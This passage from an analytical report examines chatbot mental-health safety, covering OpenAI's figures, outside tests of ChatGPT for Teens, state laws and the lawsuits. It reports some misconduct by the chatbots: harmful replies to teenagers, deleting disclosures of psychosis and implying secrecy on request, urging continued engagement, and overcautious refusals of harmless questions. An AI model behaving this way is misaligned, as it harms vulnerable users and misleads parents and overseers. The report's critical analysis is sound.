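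They may have applied different criteria or read different conversations. But OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and track its performance, so the model could have become better at satisfying the guides than at helping people. The clinicians' judgments are a better check, although OpenAI chose the clinicians from a network that had also helped define a good reply.

OpenAI did not publish how often replies fell short before the update. A 65 per cent drop could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent received one relevant reply, 42,000 replies a week would still be substandard at the higher rate and 4,200 at the lower. OpenAI also counts every reply that doesn't fully comply with its standards, so the total could include both replies that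 omit a helpline number and replies that help with a suicide plan.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported progress on conversations in which danger becomes clear only gradually. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier signs of risk, which a separate model writes and OpenAI keeps for a limited time. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks an apparently innocent question in another should therefore get a more cautious reply. OpenAI says safe replies improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations about suicide or self-harm, and by 39 per cent across separate conversations.

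A score that rose by half must have started no higher than about 67 per cent, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. So before the change, ChatGPT gave the intended reply in at most two-thirds of these long test conversations. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had claimed more than 95 per cent reliability in a different set of long conversations. Both figures can be true, because the company designs its tests to be difficult and warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. But the earlier figure didn't mean that OpenAI had solved the problem of long conversations.

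### What outside testers found in 2025

Independent tests from 2025 mostly no longer reflect current models, because developers have replaced or substantially updated the ones tested. The tests are still useful for judging the companies' claims at the time.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in August 2025 in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. They judged more than half of about 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. The group's head, Imran Ahmed, complained that the chatbot "keeps saying yes" (FOX 29, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). OpenAI replied that some conversations begin harmlessly and become more sensitive, and that it was still working on the problem.

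Later that month, researchers led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, published a more systematic comparison in *Psychiatric Services*. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the most dangerous group. In the second most dangerous group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent.

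Gemini was so cautious that it also tended to avoid harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. The study showed that developers could make a chatbot refuse the most direct requests for dangerous information, but the models weren't good at distinguishing between levels of risk. It tested only single questions, so it couldn't show how the same chatbots would respond after weeks of conversation.

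In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts and judged 43 per cent of GPT-4o's replies harmful, compared with 53 per cent of GPT-5's. That conflicts with OpenAI's claim that the newer model was safer. However, the group tested the August version of GPT-5 through OpenAI's service for software developers, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT after the October update.

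When OpenAI launched parental controls, the family technology group Common Sense Media called them "a good starting point". A few weeks later it rated ChatGPT "High Risk", while acknowledging better guardrails (Common Sense Media, 2025). In November it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford mental health laboratory. The four had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still regularly missed other conditions that affect young people (Common Sense Media, 2025). The group's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rates using chatbots for such support as an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

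Developers may have found explicit statements easiest to detect. They may also have concentrated on the subject of the lawsuits and news coverage. Either way, a teenager who never mentions suicide but describes the early signs of psychosis would have benefited much less from the improvements.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users OpenAI identifies as under 18, is a set of rules and features, not a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

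Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch it repeated the tests, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Constantin reports how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
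|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

Oregon's lawsuit bases one of its claims on this assessment. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the state's claim that ChatGPT for Teens gave no resource in response to 25 per cent of more than 200 prompts that warranted a crisis response. The assessment's figures imply 26 per cent, or about 52 prompts.

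For that number, Common Sense Media counted advice to tell a trusted adult separately, so a reply that urged a teenager to tell her mother could still count as offering no resource. The prompts also covered several conditions. For suicide and self-harm, 88 per cent of replies offered a resource both before and after the launch, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent.

The new version also can't be the cause of most of the missing resources, because 23 per cent of the earlier version's replies had none either. The difference is about six prompts, which could be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 prompts, mostly in a few subjects. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent.

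Constantin reports that the tests found no instance of ChatGPT directly facilitating suicide or self-harm, which is the most serious allegation in *Raine*. Clinical reviewers also found much of the advice sound. In conversations about eating disorders, ChatGPT refused to help hide harmful behaviour from a parent and repeatedly told the teenager to involve her mother and a doctor. If the Raines' allegations about concealment are accurate, this is a major improvement.

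The conversation around the refusal was weaker. ChatGPT asked far fewer follow-up questions than before. Its replies were about half as long but harder to read, with the average reading level rising from American eighth grade to nearly tenth grade. During one escalating conversation about psychosis, it interrupted a tester to ask which of two replies they preferred. In the clinical view, a chatbot should refuse to help with a plan and keep listening, and the version for teenagers seems better at refusing than at listening.

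ChatGPT also remained too deferential in some tests. After describing symptoms of psychosis, a tester claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget the messages and tell nobody. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but removed the disclosures from its memory. On another account, it told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although a parent had linked the account and turned on alerts. A teenager could reasonably take that as a promise of secrecy, which OpenAI might break by alerting the parent.

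The new rules on friendship also made little difference. The testers sent 168 prompts about subjects such as crushes and loneliness, and most of the replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit romance but still spoke of its likes and fears. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much time the tester spent talking to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

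Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions divided among several chats. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders with the August launch, but the alerts didn't start until 10 September.

Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that its protections work. The comparison has weaknesses, most of which the group acknowledges. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused every difference. The testers worked only in the San Francisco area and did not calculate how often they agreed with one another. They also followed scripts, and real teenagers might write less openly.

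Oregon makes broader claims. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT "prioritizes [minors'] preferences to keep them engaged". KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports an allegation that users can easily bypass the teenage version's safeguards. The assessment supports part of Oregon's case. It found that ChatGPT still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting, though the assessment can't show why OpenAI designed it that way. But ChatGPT refused much of what testers asked for about suicide.

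### What the law now requires

New York and California now require a form of crisis referral. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

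California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

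The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Character.AI's characters clearly fit, but lawyers could dispute whether ChatGPT does, since OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. If the law covers ChatGPT, the three-hour sessions without a reminder may violate it, depending on whether a court counts several chats in a row as one continuing interaction.

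From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like the disputed count of Adam Raine's referrals, a yearly total can't show whether a referral led to a phone call or the next message undid it.

Neither state requires a hard stop or an alert to a parent. On the day he signed Senate Bill 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He worried that it could amount to a ban for minors. Washington state's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further than the two earlier laws by restricting manipulative techniques that keep minors talking. According to Constantin, another new California law will require companies to turn off certain advertising and data settings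 for teenagers, but it does not directly address suicide.

China considered an approach much closer to the families' view. In December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft that would have required companies to have a person take over when a user clearly expressed an intention to die by suicide, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. China's rules on humanlike services took effect in July 2026. The draft shows that a government thought live intervention was feasible, but not how well companies can carry it out.

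### What users lost

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some of these users as attached to the model's people-pleasing style. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and admitted that losing it would frustrate some of them.

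That small percentage could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If OpenAI's total included free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who could.

Users' attachment to a model is a reason both to withdraw it and to do so carefully. The families say this attachment shows that the design was dangerous. But someone who depends on a chatbot may be particularly distressed when it disappears, even if that dependence was harming them. Character.AI reduced teenagers' hours gradually, which gave them some time to prepare. Neither company is known to have published research on how its users fared afterwards, so it is unknown how much harm withdrawal caused.

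Other users received help they didn't need. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* describes a Reddit user's complaint that when he told ChatGPT a storm had knocked over his plant, it told him to breathe and assured him that he was safe. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that ChatGPT needed to give fewer unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

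People also resented how the router worked. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT didn't notify users when it moved them to a stricter model, though they could find out which model was active by asking. OpenAI could have reduced the complaints by showing the switch. A notice during a painful conversation might make someone feel judged, but discovering the switch later could make them less willing to confide in ChatGPT again.

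The notes introduced in May 2026 carry a different risk. OpenAI's evaluators rated their factual accuracy at 4.34 out of 5 on average, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist's fictional character as evidence about the novelist. OpenAI limits the notes to serious safety concerns and reports that ordinary conversations were, on average, about as good with them as without. Results could still be poor for the few people whom the notes describe wrongly.

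The danger for parents is false reassurance. A mother who has linked her son's account may watch him less closely because she expects an alert. If the alert never comes, she could be worse off than a parent who knew no such system existed.

### How much the lawsuits had to do with it

The timing suggests the lawsuits influenced the developers. Character.AI announced its helpline pop-up on the day Garcia sued. OpenAI published its plans for parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them within five weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the launch followed their lawsuit. Some later rules, such as the December 2025 principle against helping teenagers hide harm, also match specific allegations in *Raine*.

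Some of the work had begun earlier, though. OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. In its September 2025 post, it said that its safety work was "already underway", that it had started building family features earlier that year, and that it had worked with a network of physicians over the past year. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since the post appeared after the lawsuit. But a company would struggle to design, test and launch account linking from scratch in five weeks.

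Regulators were also pressing the companies. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about parental controls. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had prompted some of that coverage and attention, so they could have influenced the decision indirectly even if the company's lawyers expected to win.

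GPT-4o's removal is the weakest evidence for the lawsuits' influence. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o before the Raines sued, and when it retired the model in February 2026, it retired several others the same day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 among the models OpenAI removed a month later, so retiring old models was routine. The company gave low use as its reason. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o for the subscribers who wanted it, but no public document shows that.

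A company also has a legal reason not to say that a lawsuit led to a safety change. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety change to prove negligence, but the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that they can use one to support a claim of strict product liability. If OpenAI said that it redesigned ChatGPT because of *Raine*, the family's lawyers might quote that to a jury. OpenAI's silence about the lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuits had no effect.

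The lawsuits probably made the companies act sooner and influenced which problems they tackled first. Internal schedules from before and after August 2025 would show how much sooner. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* observes that none of the companies' changes has been enough to stop states from suing.

### What a better score leaves unmeasured

A test score measures how a chatbot replies to the real or invented users in the test. The number of people harmed also depends on how many users are at risk and whether a substandard reply changes what they do. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about a quarter between October 2025 and September 2026. If substandard replies per user had fallen by 65 per cent over the same period, the total number of substandard replies would have fallen by about 56 per cent. Deaths might not have fallen by the same proportion,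 because most substandard replies probably don't lead to a death and some deaths follow good replies.

People can also move elsewhere. A teenager who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI might now spend more time with friends, or might have switched to a companion app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI's own figures would improve in either case.

The changes haven't ended the allegations. Mathias Habib's alleged exchange about ending his life came after OpenAI had introduced the router, parental alerts and age prediction. The alerts couldn't have reached his parents unless they had linked their accounts to his, so the effect of this safeguard depends on how many families use it as well as how well it works. His death alone can't show whether dangerous replies have become rarer.

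OpenAI introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so it could have learned more from the launch. It could still give the next safety improvement to randomly chosen teenage accounts a few weeks before the others. It could then invite teenagers in both groups to complete a confidential survey about whether they had harmed themselves, told anyone about suicidal thoughts or sought help. Clinicians would need to supervise the survey, and OpenAI shouldn't delay a fix for a known dangerous fault to create a comparison.

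Counting messages about suicide would be easier but could mislead OpenAI. If a new safeguard made teenagers feel judged, they might stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, and the count would fall even though they were no safer.
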